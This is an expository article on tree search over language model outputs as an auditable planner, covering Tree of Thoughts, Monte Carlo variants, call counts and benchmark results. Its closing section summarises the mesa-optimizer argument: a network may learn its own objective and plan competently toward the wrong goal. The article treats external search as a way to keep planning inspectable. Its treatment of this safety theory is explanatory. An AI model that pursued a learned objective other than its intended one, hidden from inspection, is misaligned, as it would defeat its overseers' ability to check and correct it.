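# Depth-limited tree search over language model outputs as a bounded, auditable planner

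## How a program searches through a language model's text

In depth-limited tree search over language model outputs, an ordinary computer program solves a problem by calling a language model many times. At each stage the program collects several candidate next steps, scores them and continues from the best ones. It stops after a fixed number of steps. Treating a problem as a tree of partial solutions goes back to Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s, and chess computers later made tree search famous. In the newer method, a language model supplies the steps and usually the scores. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. Another family, Monte Carlo tree search, uses statistics from earlier trials to decide where to search next.

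Some people hope that such programs can make an AI system's planning bounded and open to inspection. An engineer can set the limits of the search and read its record because both are in the program, outside the network. Yao and colleagues wrote that their method improves "the interpretability of model decisions", because its steps are readable sentences. How bounded and open to inspection the system's planning is depends on how much of it happens elsewhere, in the text of a single reply or in the network's own computation.

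### From tokens to trees

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The network uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. These probabilities are called the model's policy. The term also covers probabilities over larger units, such as whole steps or moves in a game.

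The simplest way to use a model is direct prompting, in which the user states the problem and the model writes the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes intermediate steps, then writes the answer with those steps in its context. This helps on arithmetic and logic, but Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting commits the model to each step once it has written it, so an early error spoils everything after it. Sampling a hundred chains and taking the most common answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because no chain can continue from another's good beginning.

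A tree search starts from a root node, which holds the problem. Each branch adds one thought, a piece of text that the search treats as a single step, and leads to a new node, which holds the problem and the thoughts on the path to it. The generator is the model call that proposes next thoughts from a node. The evaluator, either another model call or a separately trained network, scores a node. The controller is an ordinary program that calls the generator and evaluator, stores the tree, decides which nodes to extend and enforces the limits.

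Sharon describes this in the exact terms of classical search. A state is a sequence s = [z₀, z₁, …, zₜ], where z₀ is the problem prompt and every later z is a thought. A successor function maps a state to a set of states that are each one thought longer. A goal test returns true or false for a state. A node, in this stricter usage, is a state plus the controller's bookkeeping, such as a pointer to the parent node and a score. The model has no memory between calls, so each call must include the whole sequence of thoughts, and all information carried from one step of the search to the next is in text that the controller holds.

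This method is weaker than classical search because it cannot list every possible next thought, the way a chess program can list every legal move. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. The generator returns only a handful of them, and may return a different handful if called again on the same node, so the tree will lack any good step that the generator never proposes.

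The scores are also less rigorous than in classical search, where a heuristic estimates the remaining cost from a node to the goal. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that if the heuristic never overestimates that cost, the A* algorithm will find the lowest-cost solution whenever one exists. Evaluators in language model search usually estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Taking −log h converts such a chance h into a cost, but the guarantee no longer holds, because a model's estimate can be too high or too low. None of the dozen implementations in Sharon's survey computes its scores from an explicit model of the problem. Although the controller can guarantee how much it searches, it therefore can't guarantee that it keeps the right nodes.

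### Three places where planning can happen

Planning involves look-ahead, which means choosing the present step based on the consequences of later steps. A system built around a language model can look ahead in its controller, in written text or in the network's activations.

The controller carries out external search, which has a definite size and keeps every node on file as text. A model can also search in text, within its own written reasoning. It tries a step, finds that it leads nowhere, writes that it will go back, and tries another. A person can read this search, but no program sets its width or depth, and the only hard limit is the length of the reply. Latent planning leaves no text. It occurs when the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token, carry information about steps the model has not yet written and that information affects the present choice.

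A single system can combine tree search by a controller, search written out in the model's reply, and latent planning as the model computes each token. The controller may call the model hundreds of times, and the other two can occur in every call. A small controller tree therefore doesn't prove that the system does little planning overall.

Papers use the word "internal" for both search in text and latent planning, and sometimes for other things. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of reasoning methods over repeated runs, states that direct prompting relies on a model's "internal representations", meaning its activations. It also describes a Monte Carlo planner as having an "internal world model", meaning a language model that the search program calls to simulate future states. Wei and colleagues write of "internalizing" good reasoning when developers train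 a model on the results of a search, also known as distillation. A claim that a system plans internally is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning its author intends.

### The Tree of Thoughts procedure

Anyone who applies Tree of Thoughts to a new problem has to choose what counts as a thought, how to generate thoughts, how to evaluate nodes and in what order to explore them.

The designer first decides how much text counts as one thought. Yao and colleagues advise making a thought small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, yet big enough for it to assess where each one leads, so a thought should be longer than a single token but shorter than a whole book. In their tasks, a thought was a word or two in a crossword, one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, and a paragraph-long plan in a writing exercise. The depth limit counts thoughts, not tokens,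 so its meaning depends on the size of a thought. Sharon mentions a later system in which one thought can range from a single reasoning step to the entire rest of the solution.

The controller can generate k thoughts from a node by sampling or proposing. To sample, it runs the same prompt k times and relies on chance for variety. Yao and colleagues recommend this for long thoughts such as paragraphs, where two samples are rarely identical. To propose, it makes one call that asks for a list of different next steps. This suits short thoughts, because the model conditions each item on the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. Sharon is less enthusiastic about lists because, although they contain fewer duplicates, they tend to cluster around a few high-probability ideas and often vary less in meaning than independent samples.

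Evaluation also comes in two forms, scoring and voting. To score, the evaluator takes one node at a time and returns a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", often after trying a few continuations within the call. To vote, it compares several nodes and names the most promising. Voting helps when quality is hard to put on a scale. For the writing exercise, the controller collected five plans and ran five votes to choose one, then did the same with five full passages. In 100 paired comparisons, human readers preferred the resulting passage in 41 and a chain-of-thought passage in 21. A vote ranks only the nodes being compared, so, as Sharon notes, it cannot rank nodes from different parents that were never in the same comparison.

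The remaining choice is the order of exploration. The breadth-first version takes a problem x, a depth limit T and two branching limits: k, the number of thoughts per node, and b, the number of nodes to keep per level. It runs as follows.

1. Start with a set S₀ that contains only the problem x.
2. At each level t from 1 to T, call the generator on every node in Sₜ₋₁ and attach each of the k proposed thoughts to its parent. This gives a larger set S′ₜ.
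3. Score every node in S′ₜ. Keep the b nodes with the highest scores as Sₜ and drop the rest.
4. After level T, take the best node in S_T and call the model once more to write the final answer.

Sharon classifies this as beam search, because full breadth-first search would keep every node at each level. The controller never returns to a node it has dropped from the beam, even if the remaining nodes turn out badly.

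The depth-first version follows one line at a time. From the current node, the controller generates k thoughts, sorts them and takes the most promising. If the new node scores above a threshold v, the controller descends from it; otherwise it prunes the node and explores nothing beneath it. When the line passes depth T, the controller records an output, backtracks to the parent and tries the next candidate. Yao and colleagues used this version for 5×5 crosswords, where a solution takes up to ten steps.

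The breadth-first version limits the work more tightly than the depth-first version. In breadth-first search, k, b and T fix the largest possible number of nodes before the search begins. In depth-first search, the tree can grow to k + k² + … + kᵀ nodes if the evaluator prunes nothing. The depth limit alone is a weak bound in that case, so the controller needs a separate search budget. For the crosswords, Yao and colleagues stopped the search after 100 steps.

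### One puzzle by hand

Their main test was the Game of 24. The player must combine four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) describes it as a planning problem in which each action replaces two numbers with the result of combining them. Three actions reduce four numbers to one, so T = 3.

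This example uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. To keep it short, the generator proposes four thoughts per node and the controller keeps two nodes per level. The evaluator gives three verdicts on each node, and the controller counts "sure" as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0. The first level of an invented but realistic run could look like this.

| Thought | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Total |
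|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

The controller keeps the top two rows. From 4, 4, 10 the generator proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, along with 4 + 4 = 8, 4 × 4 = 16 and 4 × 10 = 40. The last three cannot lead to 24. From 6, 9, 13 it proposes 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6, and three more steps that cannot lead to 24. The controller keeps the two states that hold 4 and 6. At the third level the generator proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and the output call combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, which a line of ordinary code can check.

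The numbers 4, 10 and 22 in the third row of the table cannot be combined to make 24, but an evaluator could easily rate them "maybe" because they are of a sensible size. If the evaluator had ranked that row first and the controller had kept only one node, the search would have failed at the first step and could not have recovered.

The run also reached the pair 4 and 6 by two routes, wasting one of the two places in the beam on a duplicate. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates as an open problem for text in general, since two differently worded lines of reasoning may amount to the same thing. In this puzzle, the controller can easily detect them by sorting the remaining numbers and comparing them.

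The Game of 24 is tiny by the standards of conventional search. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has at most six results, counting subtraction and division in both orders. That makes at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 complete sequences, which a laptop can check in a moment. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* calculates that a planner could prune 88.2% of the states on average by discarding those that add nothing new. The game therefore gives little evidence of how well a controller would cope with a large problem, but it does show whether a language model can supply a controller with useful steps and scores.

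### Counting the calls

Yao and colleagues ran the test with T = 3, b = 5 and three scores per node. They did not fix k. According to *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), which describes the same protocol, k is however many next steps the language model lists. The following count assumes k = 8.

| Level | Proposal calls | New nodes | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
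| 3 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 11 | 88 | 264 |

The controller makes 276 calls for a one-line puzzle, including one output call at the end. About 96% of them are scoring calls, so an auditor reading the log would find mostly verdicts and only eleven lists of proposals.

Without pruning, the tree would hold 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 nodes. When k is at least b, the beam search creates k + (T − 1)bk nodes, so its tree grows linearly with the depth T, while the unpruned tree grows exponentially. At a depth of ten, the same settings give 368 nodes with the beam and about 1.2 billion without it.

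In 2023, Yao and colleagues reported that tree search generated about 5,500 tokens and cost 74 US cents per puzzle, compared with 6,700 tokens and 47 cents for 100 separate chains of thought. Over the assumed 276 calls, 5,500 tokens would average only about 20 per call, so either the replies were very short or the search made fewer calls. The controller also did not stop when it found a solution, which could have reduced the number of calls.

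### The 2023 result and the puzzle today

The test set came from a website with 1,362 games sorted by how long people take to solve them. Yao and colleagues took games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard, and ran them in May 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. With direct prompting, GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the games. With chain of thought it solved 4.0%, and a majority vote over 100 chains raised that only to 9.0%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% with b = 1 and 74% with b = 5.

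Extra computation alone does not account for the gain. Chain of thought reached 49% when the experimenters counted a game as solved if any of 100 chains was right, which requires an outside judge to recognize the right answer. The tree did better with a similar number of generated tokens and no such judge. The errors suggest that chains do worse because they cannot replace a bad first equation. About 60% of them had already failed after that step. Widening the beam raised the success rate from 45% to 74%, which fits this explanation because a wider beam keeps other first equations available.

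A further experiment tested the generator and evaluator separately by replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% with GPT-3.5 as evaluator, to 31% with GPT-3.5 as generator, and to 19% with GPT-3.5 as both. Good proposals therefore mattered more than good scores, but better scores also helped. When Potamitis and colleagues used a perfect evaluator on this puzzle, all three search methods they tested solved more games and varied less from run to run.

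These figures are dated because they come from a model that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Tree search still makes a large difference for such models. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model without this training, solves 10% of games with direct prompting, 9% with chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, in which the models often try an approach, drop it and start again. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a mid-sized open reasoning model, which solved 95.0% of games with a plain chain of thought. With Tree of Thoughts, at a beam width of 2, it solved the same percentage but used about 9.4 times as many tokens. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 Reasoning, solved 83.7% and 78.0% without a tree. The games were probably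 easier on average than those used in 2023. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of games out of 1,362, which suggests that Bhat and colleagues used the entire collection.

Potamitis and colleagues report results on the original 100 hard games. With direct prompting and no tree, the models they tested solved between 0 and 95.9% of the games, and the best solved far more than GPT-4 did with a tree. When they kept the model fixed at GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, and varied the method, including tree searches, scores ranged only from 0.4% to 21.3%. On this puzzle, the choice of model now matters much more than the choice of search procedure.

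Reasoning models did less well in another test. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (June 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 on 25 easier and 25 harder games and forbade the use of code. Rahman and Mishra report that these models, like the five older ones in their first round of tests, struggled to search efficiently. Each prompt contained all 25 games of a set, which is a heavier load than one game per call, and the models are well over a year old. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one high score as mastery of the puzzle under all conditions.

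The most relevant result for bounded planning is that Qwen3-30B-Thinking scores the same with tree search as in a single reply. In 2023 the controller had to keep track of alternatives because GPT-4 rarely recovered from a bad first equation. A model that does as well in one reply probably explores alternatives itself, at least partly by searching in its text. The limits k, b and T do not apply within that reply.

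## Monte Carlo tree search over tokens and reasoning steps

The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts keeps the same number of candidates at each level of the tree, regardless of their scores. In Monte Carlo tree search, the controller chooses where to search next after every trial. It starts each trial at the root, keeps statistics on each branch, and uses most of its budget on the branches that have done best so far, while still checking some it has rarely tried. Researchers developed the method for games in 2006. The original version evaluates a position by playing the game to the end, partly at random, hence the name "Monte Carlo". DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, replaced these playouts with a neural network that estimates the result directly. Planners built on language models use ideas from both versions.

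### One simulation, worked through

The controller works in cycles called simulations. Each one has four phases.

1. Selection: the controller starts at the root and moves from parent to child until it reaches a leaf, a node that has no children yet.
2. Expansion: the generator proposes up to k next steps from the leaf, and the controller attaches them as children.
3. Evaluation: the controller obtains a value for the leaf. The value comes either from a value function, which estimates the final result from the unfinished text, or from a rollout, in which the model continues to an end point and the controller scores the outcome.
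4. Backup: the controller carries this value back up the path to the root. On every branch along the way, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value.

Selection needs a rule for choosing among children. AlphaZero's rule, known as PUCT, takes the step a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the leaves found so far by taking step a from node s, and p(a|s) is the policy's probability for that step. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s,a) is the number of times the controller has taken step a from it, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours steps that have led to high-value leaves, while the second favours steps that the policy rates as likely and the search has rarely tried.

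Suppose that c = 1 and the controller is at a node with N(s) = 16 and two children.

| Child | Q | p | N | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × 4/11 = 0.07 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 × 4/7 = 0.34 | 0.84 |

The controller picks B, although A has the better average. If the leaf it then reaches below B is worth only 0.2, B's average drops to (6 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 7 = 0.46. The controller still picks B on the next simulation, because B scores 0.77 and A scores 0.67. After two more leaves worth 0.2, B's score is down to 0.66 and A's is up to 0.68, so the controller switches to A. If c were below about 0.37, the controller would have picked A initially.

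When the simulations run out, the controller usually picks the child with the most visits, because a high average over a few visits may be luck. A search that stopped right after B's first bad leaf would therefore choose A, because A would have ten visits and B only seven.

An older rule, UCT, does not use the policy. It selects the child that maximizes Q(s,a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where w has the same role as c. With w = 1, A scores 1.13 and B scores 1.18, so UCT also selects B, but for a different reason. If the policy had given B a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6, PUCT would have selected A, while UCT would still have selected B. Under PUCT, the language model's proposals determine which children exist, and its probabilities affect how soon the controller visits them.

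### Searching one token at a time

Developers often fine-tune language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model so that its text receives more reward, for instance from a classifier that scores sentiment. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate from an unfinished text how much reward the finished text will receive. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to evaluate partial texts in a tree search called PPO-MCTS.

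In PPO-MCTS, a node is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each branch adds one token. To choose a token, the controller runs S simulations. Each simulation attaches the k most likely next tokens to the selected leaf and calls the value model on that leaf once, with no rollout. The controller then uses the visit counts to pick a token, moves to the new node and repeats the process. With S = k = 50 and a limit of 20 tokens, as in one of the experiments, a continuation takes up to 1,000 simulations. Fifty simulations from a fresh root could in principle reach 50 tokens deep, but they spread over many branches, and Liu and colleagues describe only "a few steps of look-ahead".

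The backup is slightly more complicated than the plain average in the example above. During training, PPO subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting version, and the search has to include the same penalty. It therefore sets Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV̄(s′), where r is the penalty or reward at this token, γ is a discount for later rewards, and V̄(s′) is the average value found below the new node. Untried children normally start at a value of zero, but PPO's values can run into the tens, so a child with Q = 20 would beat an untried one almost regardless of the exploration term. Liu and colleagues found that the search then did little more than follow the first good option, and they fixed this by starting each untried child at its parent's value.

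The experiments with PPO-MCTS used small models that are now outdated. In the main experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to continue a negative opening in a positive tone. Ordinary sampling from the PPO-trained model succeeded 52% of the time, and PPO-MCTS succeeded 87% of the time. For the reverse task, the figures were 65% and 91%. Taking the best of 50 complete samples, as judged by the value model, gave no real improvement on either task. In a test on toxic prompts, the search cut the average worst-case toxicity score from 0.188 to 0.124. The other two tasks showed small gains. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 58.7% to 59.1%, and human raters preferred a chatbot with search by a margin of five percentage points.

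Human raters agreed that the text from the sentiment search had more of the desired tone, but they more often found the ordinary samples on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain in sentiment came from looking ahead. A variant with no tree, which only compared the values of ten candidates for each next token, reached 62%, compared with 87% for tree search. When tree search also used ten candidates, with ten simulations, it scored anywhere from 63% to 84%, depending on the settings for randomness.

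The record of such a search is awkward to read. In an example from the paper, the prompt warns against trying to fix one dangerous situation "with one", and the search changed the model's choice for the next word from "bad" to "person". The visit counts show this change, but the only explanation for it is a column of numbers from the value model.

### Searching over reasoning steps

A tree of whole reasoning steps is shallower and much easier to read than a tree of tokens. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) describes RAP, a planner that uses one language model in two roles. As an agent, the model proposes an action. As a world model, it writes out the state it predicts the action would lead to, which becomes a node in the tree. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, a state describes where every block is and an action moves one of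 them. In school mathematics problems, an action is a sub-question and the state collects the answers so far. In logic puzzles, a state is one fact and an action is the choice of a rule to apply to it.

A RAP node can be used without its history, unlike a Tree of Thoughts node, which includes the whole chain of thoughts that led to it. When the controller scores a Blocksworld action, it can show the model only the current arrangement of blocks, as if the puzzle started there. Hao and colleagues say this makes the last few steps much easier.

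RAP's evaluator scores individual steps and combines the scores along the path. Depending on the task, a step's reward may include the probability that the model assigned to the action, the share of sampled answers that agree with each other, or the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues added a hand-written rule that counts how many of the goal's conditions the new state meets. In their comparison, action probability and this rule together gave a success rate of 88%, compared with 46% for action probability alone and 21% for the rule alone. The model's evaluation of its own steps gave the lowest rate, 14%.

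The controller selects nodes by UCT and samples a fixed number of actions at each expansion. It then runs a rollout to the end of the problem or the depth limit. At each rollout step it generates several candidates and follows the one with the highest reward, calculated without the rewards that take a lot of compute. After the last simulation it usually returns the path with the highest reward.

With an ordinary chain of thought, LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta, solved 17% of Blocksworld problems that need two steps, 2% of those that need four and none of those that need six. With RAP and 20 simulations, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. GPT-4 with a chain of thought solved 50%, 63% and 40%. A six-step problem has up to 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, so 20 simulations covered very little of the space. The benefit was much smaller on school mathematics, where RAP with ten simulations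 solved 48.6% of problems and a majority vote over ten chains solved 46.8%.

The language model predicts every state in the RAP tree. If it gets a block's position wrong, the search continues from an arrangement that does not exist, and the log records the incorrect state. Ordinary code could compute the next state exactly in Blocksworld, but no such code exists for most problems stated in words.

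### Searching over actions in an environment

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) gets round this weakness by carrying out the actions and observing the results. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) connected the controller to an environment such as a Wikipedia search tool, a simulated shopping site or a program that runs code. Each node holds the task, the actions so far and the observations the environment returned.

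The evaluator scores a node only after the observation has come back. It computes V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s), where LM(s) is a score that the model writes at the end of a short assessment, SC(s) is higher for actions that the model proposed several times from the same node, and λ sets the balance. The controller selects by UCT, continues each simulation to an end point and backs up the reward from there. When a simulation fails, LATS also has the model write a short account of what went wrong, which the controller includes in the prompts of later simulations. Later simulations depend on earlier ones through this text as well as through the statistics in the tree.

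Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on 100 questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly with LATS, compared with 32% when it followed a single line of thoughts and actions. The agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, which real users could seldom provide. Accuracy fell to 37% without the model's scores in the evaluator, and to 58% without the written accounts of failure. Lowering the depth limit from the usual seven steps to four did little harm to accuracy, because most of the questions need no more than four steps and longer attempts rarely succeeded.

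The programming experiments used a different kind of node. Each action wrote a complete program, and the reward was the share of tests written by a language model that the program passed. A deeper node is therefore a later attempt at the same task, so the depth limit does not limit the number of reasoning steps.

This kind of search carries out actions while it plans. With five children per node, a depth limit of seven and 50 simulations, it can take up to 1,750 actions for one question, though successful searches expanded only about 67 nodes on average. This matters little when the actions are Wikipedia lookups, but it would matter for purchases or messages, because the controller has to return to earlier states and a sent message cannot be undone. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, classifies tasks by whether their actions can be undone. Written reasoning steps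 and code generation are reversible, web navigation, tool use and household tasks may or may not be, and conversations in which the system tries to persuade someone are not.

### AlphaZero-like search with a learned evaluator

RAP and LATS get most of their scores by prompting a general model. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) instead trained the evaluator for the task. They had a language model attempt many training problems, labelled each attempt by its outcome, and trained a second model to predict that outcome from the unfinished attempt. A separate model scored finished answers. Nodes were sequences of sentences for reasoning problems and sequences of tokens for general text.

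Training the evaluator helped most clearly on the Game of 24. A fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B generator, controlled by beam search, solved 21.0% of puzzles with GPT-3.5 as a prompted evaluator and 64.8% with the learned evaluator, which was based on a much smaller model. On school mathematics, the figures were 45.8% and 52.5%.

Feng and colleagues built two AlphaZero-like variants, which differ in whether the search can return to earlier steps. MCTS-α runs a few simulations, commits to the next step and makes the new node the root, so it can't undo that step. MCTS-Rollout starts every simulation from the original problem and continues until it has enough complete answers or reaches a compute limit. Both variants use PUCT and back up a value as soon as they reach a new leaf. Feng and colleagues also ran the original form of MCTS, which backs up values only from complete answers.

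On school mathematics problems, which are short, MCTS-α performed about as well as a breadth-first search with the same evaluator, solving 51.9% compared with 52.5%. In chess endgames, where a win can take dozens of moves, MCTS-α won 97% of games and breadth-first search won 68%. These figures are not adjusted for the additional tokens that the tree variants use. Feng and colleagues also trained the generator on the answers that the search found, a form of distillation.

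### What a controller can limit

Together these planners use five main limits.

| Limit | What it restrains | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | The number of steps between the root and a leaf | 8 for school mathematics and 64 for tokens (Feng and colleagues); 7 in LATS |
| Children per node | The number of alternatives at any one point | 5 in LATS; up to 50 in PPO-MCTS |
| Simulations | The number of trials behind a choice | 5 or 10 per step in MCTS-α; 10 or 20 per problem in RAP; up to 50 per token in PPO-MCTS |
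| Rollout length | How far the model writes beyond the leaf in one simulation | None in PPO-MCTS; to an end point or the depth limit in RAP |
| Total tokens or network passes | The whole cost of the search | 51,200 tokens per problem for MCTS-Rollout on school mathematics |

The depth limit often restricts the search less than its name suggests. For school mathematics, Feng and colleagues set it so that about 99% of the model's sampled solutions would fit, and they report that most searches never reached it. The tree usually stopped growing because the model had finished its answer. In their token-level experiment, the depth limit of 64 is likewise the length of the whole text. MCTS-α ran ten simulations per token there, and ten simulations from a fresh root cannot reach more than ten tokens ahead. When a search uses no rollouts, the number of simulations can therefore limit the tree's depth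 more tightly than the depth limit does.

These planners generally sample a node's children only once, so further simulations cannot add a step missing from that sample. On the Game of 24, raising the maximum number of children from 6 to 20 and then to 50 increased MCTS-α's score from 42% to 63% and then to 75%.

Of the five limits, only the compute cap directly bounds total computation when steps vary in length, but it can leave the controller with nothing to return. MCTS-Rollout did slightly worse on school mathematics with ten children per node than with six, because the wider trees more often reached the cap before producing an answer. The first four limits do not cap the length of a single step, so RAP also ends each call at a line break or after 2,048 tokens.

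### Uneven trees

The same budget produces very different trees under the two kinds of search. In the Game of 24 count given earlier, the breadth-first controller expands eleven nodes and creates 88 new ones, distributed across the three levels in the same way for every puzzle. A Monte Carlo controller with eleven expansions and eight children per node also creates 88 nodes, but it could place all eleven expansions on one line and reach depth eleven, or expand the root, all eight of its children and two grandchildren. The tree's shape depends on values returned during the search, so an engineer can state its maximum size in advance but not its shape.

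The unevenness lets the controller correct early misjudgements. A beam search drops a node permanently, but a Monte Carlo search updates the averages of all the steps above each new leaf, so a first step that looked poor can get more visits later if the averages of the alternatives fall. These updates also make the final tree an incomplete record, because they overwrite earlier counts and averages. An auditor needs those earlier values to see why the controller picked B over A in the worked example, so the log has to store the simulations in order.

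### Current practice

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows how widely the method now varies. Some planners store all the reasoning so far in each node, while others, such as RAP, use a state and an action. In a third group, which includes the programming version of LATS, each node is a complete solution and each branch rewrites it. Evaluators may judge steps, final answers or both, and some systems add several scores together. Li notes that the search algorithms in such systems often differ from the standard ones and are not fully specified, so an auditor can learn fairly little from the name "Monte Carlo tree search" alone.

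The backup rule now also depends on the task. For code, Wei and colleagues recommend passing up the highest value found below a node, since one program that passes its tests is enough. For mathematics, they recommend averages or sums, because scores for unfinished reasoning are noisy and a maximum would favor reasoning that scored high by chance. For questions that combine several retrieved facts, the usual choice is the minimum, because the answer is only as reliable as its least reliable fact. Under a maximum, the leaf worth 0.2 in the worked example could not have lowered B's value.

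For mathematics, their guide gives typical settings of 16 to 128 simulations, a depth of 8 to 20, and c between 1 and 4. For code it gives 16 to 64 simulations, and for agents 20 to 50, with the depth set by the length of the task. For questions over retrieved documents, it gives a depth of only 3 to 5. Wei and colleagues suggest using 20 to 30% of the computation for evaluation. They prefer Monte Carlo search to Tree of Thoughts for long problems where useful feedback is rare or early scores are misleading. They prefer Tree of Thoughts when answers must come quickly or the model's scores are already reliable. The guide's example methods all date from 2023 to 2025, so its settings reflect experience with models older than today's best.

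## The case that visible search replaces planning inside the model

If a controller already searches through possible steps, training may gain little by building a second search into the network that the controller calls. On this view, the visible tree replaces planning that would otherwise be hidden in the network's activations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this argument before Tree of Thoughts existed, in a short passage of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) on how developers might avoid producing networks that search internally. Later authors defend readable plans for a different reason, which is that people and programs can inspect them and block the bad ones.

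### Mesa-optimizers and hard-coded search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that perform well. Sometimes the network it finds is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. A network that predicted the results of several plans in its activations and picked the best would be one. Latent planning is a broader term that also covers networks that carry information about a later step without comparing alternatives.

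Mesa-optimizers worry safety researchers because developers choose the objective used in training but not the one the network learns. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would then competently plan a route to the furniture instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested writing the search algorithm by hand, so that the network supplies only the objective. The more searching the program does, the less the network needs to do. They gave Monte Carlo tree search as an example and wrote that it "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers". Hard-coding the search also lets the developer train the scoring network directly to predict the intended reward, though its scores may still be wrong in situations unlike the training data.

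Hubinger and colleagues also expected less inner search in networks that are trained on narrow tasks or cannot save intermediate results. This strengthens the case, because a network trained only to propose or score one step has a narrow task, and the controller in a tree search keeps the intermediate results. In planners such as RAP, however, the language model proposes steps and predicts states as well as scoring them, which leaves more room for inner search than if it supplied only the objective.

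The argument depends on training being able to create inner search that nobody built in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this with a game agent that learned to push boxes onto targets without a built-in planner. The agent's activations contained plans for moving the boxes, it sometimes considered variations on a plan, and it could use extra computation to improve its plans. This shows that inner search can arise, but a small game agent can't show how much a language model searches. Replying to comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of this part of the 2019 paper, one of its authors suspected that AlphaZero's network already searches a little in chess and Go and would have to search more to play as well without its tree.

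### Why varied tasks favor inner search

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to explain when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. They measured the work of searching in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining candidates in half. Training has P bits to spend on N tasks, each of which requires a completely different policy. It can spend them on ready-made responses, but must then divide them among the N tasks. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure into the network, which then contributes x bits to whichever task comes up. Each task therefore receives

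(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this sum largest, as long as f(x) is no more than P.

The paper does not specify f. If f(x) = 10x², the slope of the sum is 1 − 20x/N, which is zero at x = N/20. The results for P = 1,000 are as follows.

| Tasks (N) | Best x | Bits per task from ready-made responses | Total bits per task | Total with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
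| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 tasks, inner search brings almost no net gain. With 200, it doubles the total and takes up the whole training budget. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produced simple fixed responses in plants but, in some animals, brains that can work out what to do in a new situation.

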